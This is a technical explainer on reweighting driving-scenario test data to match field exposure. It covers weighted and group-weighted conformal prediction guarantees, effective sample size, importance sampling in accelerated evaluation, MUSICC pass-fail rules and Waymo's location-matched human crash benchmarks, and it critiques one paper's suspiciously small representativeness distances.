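Weather services publish how often it rains, and traffic counts show how much driving takes place at night, but such separate totals leave the share of rainy nights open. If rain has a total share of a and night a share of b, the share of wet nights can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, a+b−1) ≤ share of wet nights ≤ min(a, b)

If wet trips stay at 20 per cent and night trips at 30 per cent, each extra percentage point of wet-night trips adds 0.22 points to the average miscoverage, because it also changes the shares of the other three cells.

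| Wet nights | Dry days | Dry nights | Wet days | Average miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 6% (rain and darkness independent) | 56% | 24% | 14% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% | 7.1% |

A modest number of trips labelled for both conditions would narrow this range, but more precise totals would not. If 12 out of 200 independent trips were wet nights, the 95 per cent interval for their share would be about 3 to 9 per cent. With the totals known, miscoverage would then be between roughly 3.3 and 4.7 per cent.

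The problem grows with the number of variables. Five two-level variables have five separate totals, but the frequencies of their 32 cells require 31 independent numbers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reduce the 31 to eight in their example by assuming that weather and speed depend only on the type of road and that traffic depends only on the time of day. This makes weather and darkness independent. With totals of 30 per cent for adverse weather and 35 per cent for night, the frequency of adverse nights is then 10.5 per cent, while the totals alone would allow anything from 0 to 30 per cent.

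They warn that ignoring correlations can bias the assessment and recommend a sensitivity analysis if the developer has to assume independence. The range above gives the extreme values to try.

### Distance between a scenario suite and the field

Once a developer has field frequencies, she can measure how far her data set differs from them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe several earlier methods. Langner and colleagues (2023) calculate a statistical distance between open-road test data and reference statistics for the ODD. De Gelder and colleagues (2022) compare generated scenarios with recorded ones using a joint density of the driving parameters, so the comparison covers correlations between parameters as well as the distribution of each one.

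In *Creating a Framework for the Representativeness Assessment of Automated Driving Safety Assurance*, Hiller, Kalyagina and Eckstein (2022) focus on the source of the reference. They check weather and road parameters against several data sources, including OpenStreetMap, meteorological services, traffic counters and accident databases. In his doctoral thesis, *Representativeness analysis of driving data*, Hiller identifies combinations that are over- or under-represented, such as rain on a two-lane motorway with a speed limit of 100. He then calculates how many more kilometres a fleet must record to balance the data.

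The number of extra trips needed to balance a log depends on its most over-represented cell. Suppose the office worker's log has 70 trips on dry days, 15 on dry nights, 12 on wet days and 3 on wet nights, and has to match a service where the shares are 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent. For the 70 dry-day trips to make up half the log, it must grow from 100 trips to 140 by adding 13 on dry nights, 16 on wet days and 11 on wet nights.

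According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, such methods treat the reference data as a reliable stand-in for the true operational domain. Their own method allows for uncertainty about it. The analyst begins with a guess y_k for the share of each cell and a prior strength n0, which is the number of imaginary cases that the guess is worth. She then adds the field counts c_k from n real cases. The result is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over all sets of shares that sum to one, and its mean for cell k is

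(n0 × y_k + c_k) / (n0 + n)

In an example with 32 cells, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use n0 values from 5 to 20. They assess a suite of 1,600 synthetic scenarios that deliberately over-represent difficult conditions. The total variation distance between the suite and the estimated field frequencies is 0.0011 to 0.0045, and they conclude that the suite is highly representative.

These distances are suspiciously small. Even a suite with exactly the right shares would be about 0.05 away from the frequencies in 1,600 independent field cases, because of chance variation in the counts. The paper does not describe a separate field sample, and it uses the same symbol for the suite's counts and the field counts. If the example used the suite's own counts as field data, the formula for the mean would give

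reported distance = n0/(n0+1600) × distance between the suite and the initial guess

The first factor is tiny whatever the suite looks like. The published results fit this pattern.

| n0 | Reported distance | n0/(n0+1600) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.00312 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.00621 | 0.365 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.01235 | 0.366 |

The paper also gives 0.0031 for n0 = 15, where the pattern predicts 0.0034. The paper's explanation is consistent with this pattern, since it attributes the growing distance to a stronger prior that moves the estimate "away from the empirical scenario suite". The paper most likely compared the suite with a slightly altered copy of itself, so the distance was bound to be near zero.

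The paper gives enough detail to calculate the distance between the suite and the example's assumed field frequencies. The suite's designers multiplied the weight of adverse weather by 1.4, urban roads by 1.3, night by 1.25, heavy traffic by 1.2 and low speeds by 1.15, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. This weighting produces a distance of about 0.106, more than twenty times the largest reported value. It doesn't explain the table's ratio of 0.366, which is larger than the 0.29 for a suite with equal numbers in all 32 cells. The scaling supports the reading above, but the absolute values do not agree with the stated multipliers.

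The difference matters for a safety case. If the prediction sets miss the truth in 10 per cent of the suite's cases, deployed miscoverage can be at most about 10.5 per cent with a distance of 0.0045, but up to 20.6 per cent with a distance of 0.106. The cell that the suite under-represents most is fast driving on a clear highway in light daytime traffic, which is 1.5 times as common in the assumed field frequencies as in the suite. The limit on ratios from the previous section therefore gives a maximum of 15 per cent, below the 20.6 per cent, provided that behaviour within each cell is the same.

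The interval from 0.0011 to 0.0045 also leaves out most of the uncertainty. It covers changes in the strength of the initial guess, but not changes in the guess itself or chance variation in the field counts. An empty cell's estimated frequency comes entirely from the guess. With y_k = 1/32 and 1,600 field cases, the estimate ranges from 0.0001 to 0.0004 as n0 goes from 5 to 20, although the data alone are consistent with a frequency as high as 0.0019.

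Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the suite and the field estimate often come from the same limited real-world data set, and that treating them as independent can hide biases common to both. They leave this problem for future work. A developer can avoid it by estimating q_k from a log that was not used to build the catalogue, but that log has to be large. To reduce the distance that arises by chance in the 32-cell example from 0.05 to 0.01, she would need about 43,000 independent field cases.

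## How a catalogue is reweighted, and what is then guaranteed

A developer who has measured the deployment frequencies can keep her threshold and calculate how often the prediction sets will miss the truth in deployment, or she can choose a new threshold that meets the target there.

### The reweighted average

To estimate deployed miscoverage at a fixed threshold, the developer tests the system on cases that she did not use for calibration. She takes the share of misses in each cell and weights it by that cell's deployment frequency:

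estimated miscoverage in deployment = sum over k of q_k × (misses in cell k / cases tested in cell k)

The catalogue's shares p_k do not affect this estimate. Pollsters correct a sample with too many pensioners in the same way.

If the frequencies are known, the standard error of this estimate is

√(sum over k of q_k² × r_k × (1−r_k) / n_k)

where n_k is the number of cases tested in cell k. With 250 tests per cell in the four-cell example, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the office worker's 2.8 per cent and 1.5 points for the recovery service's 16.9 per cent. The second estimate is less precise because half of it depends on 250 wet nights, where misses are also the least predictable.

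The recovery service's rate is well above a 10 per cent target, so the developer needs a higher threshold for it.

### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate such a threshold. Covariate shift means that the distribution of a model's inputs, or covariates, differs between calibration and deployment. The method changes only the last steps of conformal prediction.

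1. Give each calibration case a weight equal to the probability of its inputs in deployment divided by their probability in the calibration data. If only the frequencies of cells have changed, this ratio is q_k/p_k.
2. Give the new case its own weight, and treat its unknown score as infinite.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to one.
4. Sort the scores and add up the weights from the smallest score upwards. The threshold is the score at which the running total reaches 1-alpha.

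With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule from the background section. The infinite score in step 2 has the same effect as the "+1" in that formula. The ratios only need to be correct up to a common factor, because step 3 cancels it.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the resulting prediction sets contain the truth with probability at least 1-alpha in deployment. The proof assumes that the ratios are correct, that deployment includes no inputs with zero probability in the calibration data, and that the distribution of the true answer for a given input is the same in deployment as in the calibration data. For example, if the same camera image of a car ahead tends to go with a greater distance in deployment than in the catalogue, weighting by inputs cannot correct the error.

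"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests the weighting method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise from NASA. Each of 5,000 random splits of the data included an extra test set that favoured certain frequencies and air-flow conditions according to a known formula. Unweighted prediction intervals with a 90 per cent target covered 90.2 per cent of outcomes in the unshifted test data but only 82.2 per cent in the shifted data. Weighting by the known formula raised coverage in the shifted data to 90.8 per cent. Coverage varied more between splits than without a shift, because the weighted threshold depends mainly on the few cases with large weights.

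### One weight per cell

The aerofoil data have five numerical inputs and a shift that the experimenters designed. A vehicle's inputs are camera images, and nobody can say how much more probable one particular image is in deployment. Bhattacharyya and Barber therefore study group-weighted conformal prediction, in which the ratio depends only on the cell. Every calibration case in cell k receives the weight

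q_k / n_k

where n_k is now the number of calibration cases in that cell. The weights in a cell then add up to its deployment frequency. The threshold is the score at which the running total of weights reaches 1-alpha.

The following table shows the calculation for ten calibration cases, five dry and five wet, with a coverage target of 80 per cent. The last three columns give the running total for three deployments.

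| Error | Cell | 50% dry, 50% wet | 80% dry, 20% wet | 20% dry, 80% wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | Dry | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 m | Dry | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 m | Dry | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 m | Wet | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 m | Dry | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 m | Wet | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 1.3 m | Dry | 0.70 | **0.88** | 0.52 |
| 1.6 m | Wet | **0.80** | 0.92 | 0.68 |
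| 2.2 m | Wet | 0.90 | 0.96 | **0.84** |
| 3.1 m | Wet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same ten drives give a threshold of 1.6 metres for the balanced deployment, 1.3 metres for the mostly dry one and 2.2 metres for the mostly wet one. In the larger four-cell example, reweighting the equal-share catalogue gives the thresholds already calculated for the two fleets, about 1.1 metres for the office worker and 2.5 metres for the recovery service.

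This method suits scenario catalogues because the guarantee holds for any fixed numbers n_k. The developer can decide to stage 250 wet nights without treating her catalogue as a random sample. Because one threshold applies everywhere, the vehicle also doesn't need to detect which cell it is in, as it would if each cell had its own threshold. However, the guarantee is only for the average over the deployment, so wet nights can still have far more than 10 per cent miscoverage.

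Weighting by cell requires a stronger assumption than weighting by exact inputs, because the joint distribution of inputs and true answers within each cell must be the same in the catalogue and in deployment. If the catalogue's wet nights include too much drizzle, exact input ratios could in principle correct for it, but a single weight for "wet night" cannot.

The developer should calculate the weights from the actual number of cases in each cell, not from the shares she planned or from a separate sample. In Bhattacharyya and Barber's simulations with five groups and 100 calibration cases, weights from a separate sample of 100 tended to give too little coverage, while weights from the calibration counts did not. If a cell happens to have too many cases, using its actual count lowers the weight of each one, which offsets the excess.

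### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses the same idea as ordinary conformal prediction, applied inside each cell.

1. Suppose that the new case is a wet night. It is exchangeable with the calibration set's wet nights, so swapping it with any one of them leaves all probabilities unchanged.
2. The probability that the new case's score is at or below the threshold therefore equals the probability that the swapped calibration case's score is at or below a threshold computed with the new case in its place.
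3. The swap changes only one score in the weighted calculation, and that score has weight q_k/n_k. The threshold after the swap is therefore at least as high as the original calculation would give at the slightly lower level 1 − alpha − q_k/n_k.
4. The same holds for every case in every cell if q_k/n_k is replaced by its largest value. By the definition of the threshold, calibration cases with scores at or below this lower threshold have at least 1 − alpha − max(q_k/n_k) of the total weight. Averaging over all possible swaps with these weights gives the result.

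The guarantee is therefore

P(set contains truth) ≥ 1 − alpha − max over k of (q_k / n_k)

where the maximum includes only cells that have calibration cases. The possible loss of coverage is the largest weight that any single calibration case can have.

An earlier bound by Lei and Candès limits the loss to half the average error in the weights. Bhattacharyya and Barber point out that this bound is very pessimistic when there are many groups. With 32 equally common cells and 8,000 cases to estimate their shares, it would allow a loss of about 2.5 percentage points. The new bound allows 0.0125 points with 250 calibration cases per cell.

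### The price of estimated frequencies

So far the q_k have been exact, but in practice the developer estimates them from a field log. Bhattacharyya and Barber show that if the log has m independent cases from the deployment, using its observed shares lowers the guarantee by only a further 1/(m+1). Each field case needs a label for its cell but not for its true answer, so nobody has to measure the actual distance to the car ahead.

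The 1/(m+1) term is much smaller than the error in the frequencies. If wet nights make up 3 per cent of deployment, their observed share among 2,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, whereas 1/(m+1) is 0.05 points. The guarantee holds on average over possible field logs, some with too many wet nights and others with too few. The proof works by adding the new case to the log, which changes the observed shares by a total variation distance of at most 1/(m+1). The new case is exchangeable with the m others, so it behaves like a random draw from the enlarged log.

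Suppose the catalogue has 250 cases in each of the four cells and the deployment is the office worker's, with shares of 70, 15, 12 and 3 per cent. The largest weight, for a dry day, is 0.70/250 = 0.0028. A field log of 2,000 independent cases adds 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. The total possible loss is 0.0033 whatever alpha is, so it matters much more for strict targets.

| Permitted miscoverage (alpha) | Guaranteed upper limit |
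|---|---|
| 10% | 10.33% |
| 1% | 1.33% |
| 0.1% | 0.43% |

At alpha = 0.10 the loss is negligible, but at alpha = 0.001 it is more than three times the allowance. The developer could reduce the loss to a tenth of that allowance by using 20,000 calibration cases in the same proportions as deployment and about 20,000 field cases.

The method does not indicate when data are too scarce for the target. Ordinary conformal prediction then returns an infinite threshold. The group-weighted version leaves out the infinite score, so with full scenario coverage it returns a finite threshold even for 1,000 cases and alpha = 0.001.

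Bhattacharyya and Barber also give a corrected version that restores the full 1-alpha guarantee for known frequencies. For a new case in cell k, it replaces alpha with alpha − q_k/n_k and makes the set infinite if the result is negative. In this example, alpha = 0.10 becomes 0.0972 on dry days, a barely noticeable change. With alpha = 0.001, the corrected version returns an infinite interval on every dry day because 0.001 − 0.0028 is negative. (To apply the correction, the vehicle does have to know its cell.)

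### Small and empty cells

Scenario coverage helps here in a way it did not for the unweighted bound, because a minimum count in each cell limits how much coverage the reweighting can lose. If every cell has at least 100 calibration cases, no case can have a weight above 1/100, so the loss is at most one percentage point, whatever the frequencies are. Calculating the threshold still requires the frequencies.

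One small group can determine how much coverage is lost. In a simulation with an 80 per cent coverage target, Bhattacharyya and Barber divided the population into between 5 and 50 equally common groups with separate ranges of scores. They compared one case per group, 100 cases per group, and 100 cases in every group except one, which had a single case. They chose that group so that the threshold would probably fall near its scores. Coverage with this one small group was almost as poor as with one case in every group.

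They calculate the exact loss for a similar construction with K equally common groups:

1 / (K × (smallest n_k + 1))

With five groups and a single case in the smallest, coverage is 70 per cent instead of 80. With 50 groups it is 79 per cent, because the small group makes up only 2 per cent of the deployment. Bhattacharyya and Barber designed this arrangement to be as difficult as possible, and they note that in typical problems the average group size may matter more than the smallest. A developer can't usually tell in advance which cell's scores will lie near the threshold, so the minimum count deserves attention even if most cells are full.

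The method treats all the scores in an empty cell as infinite. Suppose that wet nights make up 3 per cent of the office worker's trips and that the catalogue has none. With a 10 per cent target, those 3 per cent count as misses, which leaves 7 per cent for misses on other trips. The threshold therefore has to cover 0.90/0.97, or 92.8 per cent, of the other trips. Under the exponential assumption, this raises the threshold only from about 1.1 to 1.2 metres. The average guarantee still holds, but it offers no protection on wet nights.

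For the recovery service, wet nights make up half of the deployment, more than the 10 per cent allowance, so the threshold becomes infinite. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that if the combined frequency of the empty cells exceeds alpha, any method that guarantees coverage for all distributions must produce numerical prediction sets of infinite average length.

### Effective sample size

Reweighted data are usually less informative than the same number of cases drawn directly from the deployment. The standard measure of this is the effective sample size, attributed to the statistician Leslie Kish:

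effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all n weights are equal, the result is n. If one case has nearly all the weight, it is close to one. For weights that depend only on the cell, the formula becomes

effective sample size = 1 / (sum over k of q_k² / n_k)

The table gives the results for 1,000 calibration cases. The shares are for dry days, dry nights, wet days and wet nights, in that order.

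| Calibration set | Deployment | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | Office worker, 70/15/12/3 | 474 |
| 25/25/25/25 | Recovery service, 10/20/20/50 | 735 |
| 70/15/12/3 | Office worker, 70/15/12/3 | 1,000 |
| 70/15/12/3 | Recovery service, 10/20/20/50 | 112 |

Reweighting the office worker's log for the recovery service wastes almost nine-tenths of the data. The log's 30 wet nights have to represent half of the deployment, so each gets a weight of 1/60, while its 700 dry days represent a tenth and get 1/7,000 each. A staged catalogue with equal shares works much better for the recovery service and is still adequate for the office worker. A developer who does not yet know where her system will run therefore has a good reason to spread her data evenly and reweight it later.

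The effective sample size is a rule of thumb because it depends only on the weights, not on the errors. In the first row, it implies a standard error of 0.8 percentage points for the office worker's 2.8 per cent miscoverage, but the exact formula for the reweighted average gives 0.5. The rule overstates the standard error here because most of the weight is on dry days, where misses are rare and the rate is easy to estimate. In the last row, it understates the standard error, at 3.5 points instead of 4.2, because the heavily weighted wet nights also have the most variable outcomes.

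### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

The results so far average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, but a safety case depends on the one she has. Weighting usually makes the true miscoverage vary more between sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a bound for the individual set. In its experiments, miscoverage with the unadjusted weighted threshold exceeded the permitted level for roughly half of the calibration sets.

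The remedy is to calculate the weighted threshold at a level somewhat above 1-alpha. Pournaderi derives how much higher it must be for miscoverage to stay within alpha for, say, 95 per cent of calibration sets. Suppose the developer's 1,000 cases are independent draws from an equal-share catalogue and she wants at most 10 per cent miscoverage for the office worker. By the paper's simplest formula, she has to raise the level from 90 to 94 per cent, which makes the intervals about a quarter wider under the exponential assumption. With 10,000 cases, she has to raise it only to 91.2 per cent.

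The required increase depends on how the large weights are distributed. Pournaderi's main example is a subgroup that makes up 0.05 per cent of the calibration data but about 1 per cent of the deployment. Each of its cases has a weight of about 21, while every other case has a weight of 0.99. Earlier bounds used the largest weight, so the calibration set counted as 21 times smaller. But if the permitted miscoverage is 5 per cent, the subgroup can account for at most about a fifth of the permitted misses. The new bound uses the average weight over the 5 per cent of deployed cases with the largest weights. This average is 5.2, so the calibration set counts as about five times smaller.

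Kish's formula would reduce the set by a factor of only 1.2. Pournaderi proves that every method with a single threshold incurs the loss of precision from this smaller factor for at least one distribution of scores. The actual loss for the weighted threshold lies between the losses from the two factors, and is largest when the system's biggest errors occur in the most heavily weighted cases.

The table shows how much wider the intervals were than with the unadjusted weighted threshold in simulations of this subgroup. All three methods kept miscoverage at or below 5 per cent in about 95 per cent of calibration sets or more. Random thinning, a method by Park and colleagues, keeps each case with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the remaining cases resemble those in deployment. Here it discards about 95 per cent of the data. The last method does not reweight the cases. It sets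 the target miscoverage at 4 per cent instead of 5, because the change in frequencies can add at most about one percentage point.

| Calibration cases | Weighted, at a raised level | Random thinning | No weights, stricter target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19% | 37% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 8% | 7% |

With 2,000 or 5,000 cases, leaving the cases unweighted and adding an allowance for the shift gave the narrowest intervals of the three methods. Reweighting did better only with the largest calibration set. A developer whose catalogue is already close to the deployment may therefore gain little from weights, if she can put a firm limit on the remaining distance. This would not work for the office worker, whose trips are at a distance of 0.45 from the equal-share catalogue, far above any reasonable allowance.

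The office worker's threshold is subject to chance error from both the calibration scores and the field log. Under the exponential assumption, with 250 calibration cases per cell and a 10 per cent target, chance variation in the scores gives the true miscoverage a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. Chance variation in a field log of 2,000 independent cases contributes only about 0.2 points, and even a log of 100 contributes about 0.8. At ordinary error levels, estimating the frequencies takes little effort compared with collecting labelled calibration cases, provided the field cases are a sound sample of the deployment and each cell has the same contents in both places.

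### Estimating weights without cells

The list of cells makes estimation easy because the developer only has to count. To weight by continuous inputs such as speed, gap or the features of an image, she has to estimate a ratio for every possible value. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabelled field inputs. The classifier's odds that an input came from the field are proportional to the required weight. Where the calibration set has very few similar cases, these odds can become very large, and a handful of cases then determine the threshold.

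*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching instead. This method chooses weights between zero and a fixed maximum so that the weighted averages of many smooth functions of the inputs match the field sample's averages. The paper's bound on the coverage error has one part for the remaining mismatch and another that shrinks as the square root of the effective sample size grows. The bound explains why extreme weights are harmful, but it is too loose to use as a figure in a safety case. With an effective sample size of 474 and 95 per cent confidence, the second part alone is about 29 percentage points.

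The tests used five sets of molecules, and the 15 per cent of each set that differed most from the rest served as the deployment data. On data about inhibiting HIV, the average gap between actual and target coverage was 18.5 percentage points without weights. Poor weights from a classifier increased the gap to 29.7 points, while kernel mean matching reduced it to 8.7. A selective version, which makes no prediction for molecules unlike those in the calibration set, reduced it to 1.3 points but rejected half of the test molecules. A vehicle would need a safe fallback for every rejected case, and the coverage result applies only to the cases that remain.

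Pournaderi shows that errors in the weights affect coverage only through the part related to the scores. In a simulation with five inputs, weights from a kernel density estimate implied a deployment distribution at a total variation distance of 0.19 from the true one, yet they changed coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points. The weights were still useless for a guarantee on the individual calibration set. The largest estimated weight was 36, compared with a true maximum of about 4, and the required increase in the level exceeded the allowance for misses.

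Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, calculate a probability distribution for the deployed miscoverage at each threshold. The method repeatedly multiplies the weights by random numbers, and each repetition represents one plausible version of the deployment. The developer chooses the smallest threshold that keeps miscoverage at or below alpha in, for example, 95 per cent of the repetitions. Lou and Luo derive Kish's effective sample size as the measure of how concentrated the miscoverage distribution is.

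The calculation treats the estimated weights as correct, so Lou and Luo add a separate bound for the case when they are not. Apart from chance variation in the calibration set, deployed miscoverage exceeds alpha by at most

(error in the weights) × (variation in miscoverage between inputs) + (change in outcomes for given inputs)

For cells, the product in this bound has the same form as the earlier limit, D × (largest r_k − smallest r_k). D is now the distance between the estimated and true deployment frequencies, and the gap between the largest and smallest r_k is taken at the threshold where it is widest. With 2,000 field cases from the office worker's deployment, D would typically be about 0.012. Under the exponential assumption, the widest gap is about 46 percentage points, so the product is about half a percentage point. If all cells had the same miscoverage at every threshold, the product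 would be zero no matter how wrong the estimated frequencies were.

A developer can use her calibration data to examine how much miscoverage varies between inputs. The error in the weights is harder to check. A very low effective sample size can be a sign that the weights are badly wrong, but a high one does not prove that they are right; as Lou and Luo put it, "absence of alarm is not evidence of safety". She cannot estimate the last term in the bound from unlabelled field data at all. With a log of 20,000 trips she could estimate very precisely how often wet nights occur, but without the true distances she could not tell whether the system's errors on those nights are larger than in the catalogue.

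## Attempts to match scenario tests to field exposure

The four attempts in this section apply field frequencies to crash rates instead of conformal thresholds, using the reweighted average from the previous section. They differ in where the frequencies came from and whether anyone could check the answer.

### MUSICC: exposure in a pass-fail rule

MUSICC is a British scenario catalogue intended for type approval, in which a regulator clears a vehicle design for the road. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, proposed a way to combine the results of its many simulated tests into one pass-or-fail decision. Some of their rules are absolute, such as failing any car that collides while everyone else behaves reasonably. Other outcomes, such as a crash after another driver's reckless move, may happen occasionally, so the decision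 depends on how often they do.

MUSICC calls a scenario category a functional scenario, and an individual scenario with a value for every parameter a concrete scenario. The rule needs three inputs:

- λ, the highest tolerable rate of outcomes of a given severity, per hour of driving
- e, the exposure of the functional scenario, for example in encounters per hour
- p(x), the probability of each concrete scenario x once the functional scenario occurs

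The tester draws concrete scenarios according to p(x), simulates them, and compares the share with a severe outcome to

permitted share = λ / e

Suppose a regulator tolerates one injury from cut-ins per 100,000 hours of driving, and a car meets five cut-ins an hour, close to the 4.7 that TNO counted on its test route. The permitted rate is then 0.00001/5, or two injuries per million cut-ins. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the car meets this limit, the tester needs about 1.5 million simulated cut-ins without an injury. If the car actually meets ten cut-ins an hour, the permitted rate halves and the tester needs about three million.

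An error in e therefore affects the decision in full. De Gelder and colleagues note in their review of scenario metrics that ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, sorts exposure into classes that differ by an order of magnitude. Values that coarse could make the permitted share several times too large or too small.

The rule also depends on how finely the catalogue divides its scenarios, because the same λ applies to each functional scenario. If the catalogue's owner splits cut-ins into those from the left and those from the right, each occurring 2.5 times an hour, the permitted share doubles to four per million for each. A car that barely passes would then injure people in cut-ins at twice the rate the regulator first tolerated.

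The proposal handles hard cases well. A tester may run any number of tests of a demanding functional scenario, because the number of tests doesn't affect the permitted share. Within each functional scenario, however, Myers and Saigol require the tests to represent the real world. They therefore ask for the distribution within each functional scenario as well as the scenario's frequency, which most measures of scenario coverage ignore.

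Rare outcomes make the rule hard to apply. In an example from Myers and Saigol, the limit for a common scenario is one severe outcome in ten million, and a tester runs ten million simulations. Even if none has a severe outcome, the tests don't show that the car is safe, because a car exactly at the limit would have a 37 per cent chance of the same result. Two severe outcomes don't show that it is unsafe either. Myers and Saigol give the probability of this result as 0.18, but that is the chance of exactly two. The usual test counts two or more, which has a probability of 0.26. Three or more has a probability of 0.08, so even three severe outcomes wouldn't show that the car is unsafe at the 5 per cent level. About 30 million tests with no severe outcomes would be enough to show that it is safe.

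Myers and Saigol suggest counting less serious outcomes, such as reduced safety margins, when serious ones are too rare to count. This also requires assuming that the rates of minor and serious failures rise and fall together.

Myers and Saigol assume that the three inputs are "calculated externally" and then stored or set by others. They built a working version of the scoring rules in a driving simulator. Users from more than 50 organisations tried the catalogue, but to their knowledge nobody had yet used it in a real vehicle approval. The proposal shows where exposure belongs in a decision but supplies no exposure data, and there were no field outcomes to compare it with.

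### Accelerated evaluation: oversampling danger and correcting for it

Zhao and Peng, at the University of Michigan, had already worked on the shortage of severe outcomes. *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) estimates that a test fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, most of them uneventful, to show with 80 per cent confidence that an automated vehicle is 90 per cent safer than human drivers. Their method, accelerated evaluation, replaces much of the uneventful driving with dangerous encounters and then corrects the result for the substitution.

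The correction is importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of encounter x in ordinary traffic and g(x) its probability in the test. For N simulated encounters,

estimated crash rate = (1/N) × sum over crashes of f(x)/g(x)

The ratio f(x)/g(x) is the continuous version of q_k/p_k. If the tester makes an encounter 500 times as common as it is on the road, each occurrence counts for 1/500.

For example, suppose one cut-in in a thousand is dangerous, and the vehicle crashes in 1 per cent of dangerous cut-ins and never in the others. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 cut-ins, so 10,000 ordinary simulations would probably produce no crashes. If the tester makes half of the 10,000 cut-ins dangerous, she should see about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and 50 × 0.002/10,000 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 500 times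 as many runs for the same precision.

Kish's effective sample size doesn't capture the gain from this design, because the crashes all occur where the weights are small. By that measure, half of the simulations would appear to be wasted. Oversampling works well when the tester knows which encounters cause crashes. If the vehicle also crashes in cut-ins that she considered harmless, those few crashes have weights of about 2 and can dominate the estimate.

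Zhao and Peng built their traffic model from recordings made in two programmes in south-east Michigan. In one, 108 volunteers drove 16 instrumented cars for 213,309 miles. The other involved more than 2,800 vehicles and over 25 million miles between August 2012 and June 2014. They kept the events in which an automated vehicle would have to react to a human driver, and described the driver's behaviour with probability distributions. They applied the method to car-following and cut-ins.

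Zhao and Peng claim that the method reduces the required driving by a factor of 300 to 100,000, which would cut the 11 billion miles to between 110,000 and about 37 million. They add that evaluators still need far more field data and more types of scenario, including left turns, pedestrians, cyclists and the effects of snow and fog on sensors.

To check the method, they compared accelerated simulations with simulations at ordinary frequencies. Agreement between the two shows that the weights undo the oversampling, but not that f describes the traffic in another city, or even in Michigan, since both simulations use the same f. If dangerous cut-ins were three times as common in deployment as in the recordings, both would give a third of the true crash rate.

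Feng and colleagues, also at Michigan, extended the approach from single encounters to continuous traffic in papers published in 2021 and 2023. The simulated vehicles around the car under test behave normally most of the time and make dangerous manoeuvres only at selected moments. The weight of a crash is the product of the probability ratios at those moments. In the 2023 paper, *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, a real car drove on test tracks among simulated vehicles, and the team reported that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Using a real car reduces uncertainty about how the vehicle responds, but the frequencies still come from a model of traffic.

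According to de Gelder and colleagues, density estimates generally work poorly as the number of parameters grows, so researchers commonly simplify that model by treating the parameters as independent. Their paper cites 2021 work by Feng and colleagues as an example. As with rain and darkness, the true frequency of a combination can be far higher than independence implies. If 5 per cent of cut-ins have a very short gap and 5 per cent a very high closing speed, f could be too low by a factor of 20 for cut-ins with both, which would cancel much of the method's gain in precision.

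### Waymo: matching human drivers to where its cars drive

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities and compares their crash rates with those of human drivers. Its taxis spend more time than the average driver in busy districts and in the evening, when crashes are more common. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), by Chen, Scanlon and three other Waymo researchers, therefore calculates what the human crash rate would be if people drove in the same places as the taxis and, separately, at the same times.

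This calculation reweights the comparison group, uses no scenario catalogue, and leaves the taxis' own crash rate unchanged. It is still informative about reweighting because its weights have the same form as q_k/p_k and the deployment frequencies come from the deployed fleet itself.

Chen and colleagues divided three counties into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell s, they divided the number of human-driven cars in police-reported crashes in 2022 by an estimate of the miles that people drove there. They then averaged these rates using Waymo's mileage:

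matched benchmark = [sum over s of (Waymo miles in s × human crash rate in s)] / total Waymo miles

The calculation uses 21.9 million driverless Waymo miles up to June 2024, which the company measured from vehicle positions and wheel rotations. The human mileage comes from federal estimates of traffic on each road. Chen and colleagues left out the roughly 0.01 per cent of Waymo's miles that fell in cells without such an estimate.

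In San Francisco, matching raised the human benchmark by 38 per cent, from 5.86 to 8.08 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's cars drove throughout the county, so they and human drivers had almost the same support at this level of detail, and the entire change came from the frequencies. A driverless car with 6.5 crashes per million miles would be 11 per cent above the county average but 20 per cent below the matched benchmark.

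The table gives the ratio of the matched benchmark to the ordinary one for each county.

| Crash severity | San Francisco | Maricopa (Phoenix) | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police report | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any reported injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Suspected serious injury or worse | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

No single correction would work for all crash severities. In Los Angeles, the districts where Waymo drives have more injury crashes per mile than the county as a whole, but about the same rate of serious ones. The figures for deaths are based on few crashes, and in San Francisco the 90 per cent interval for the ratio of the district rate to the county rate runs from 0.88 to 1.34.

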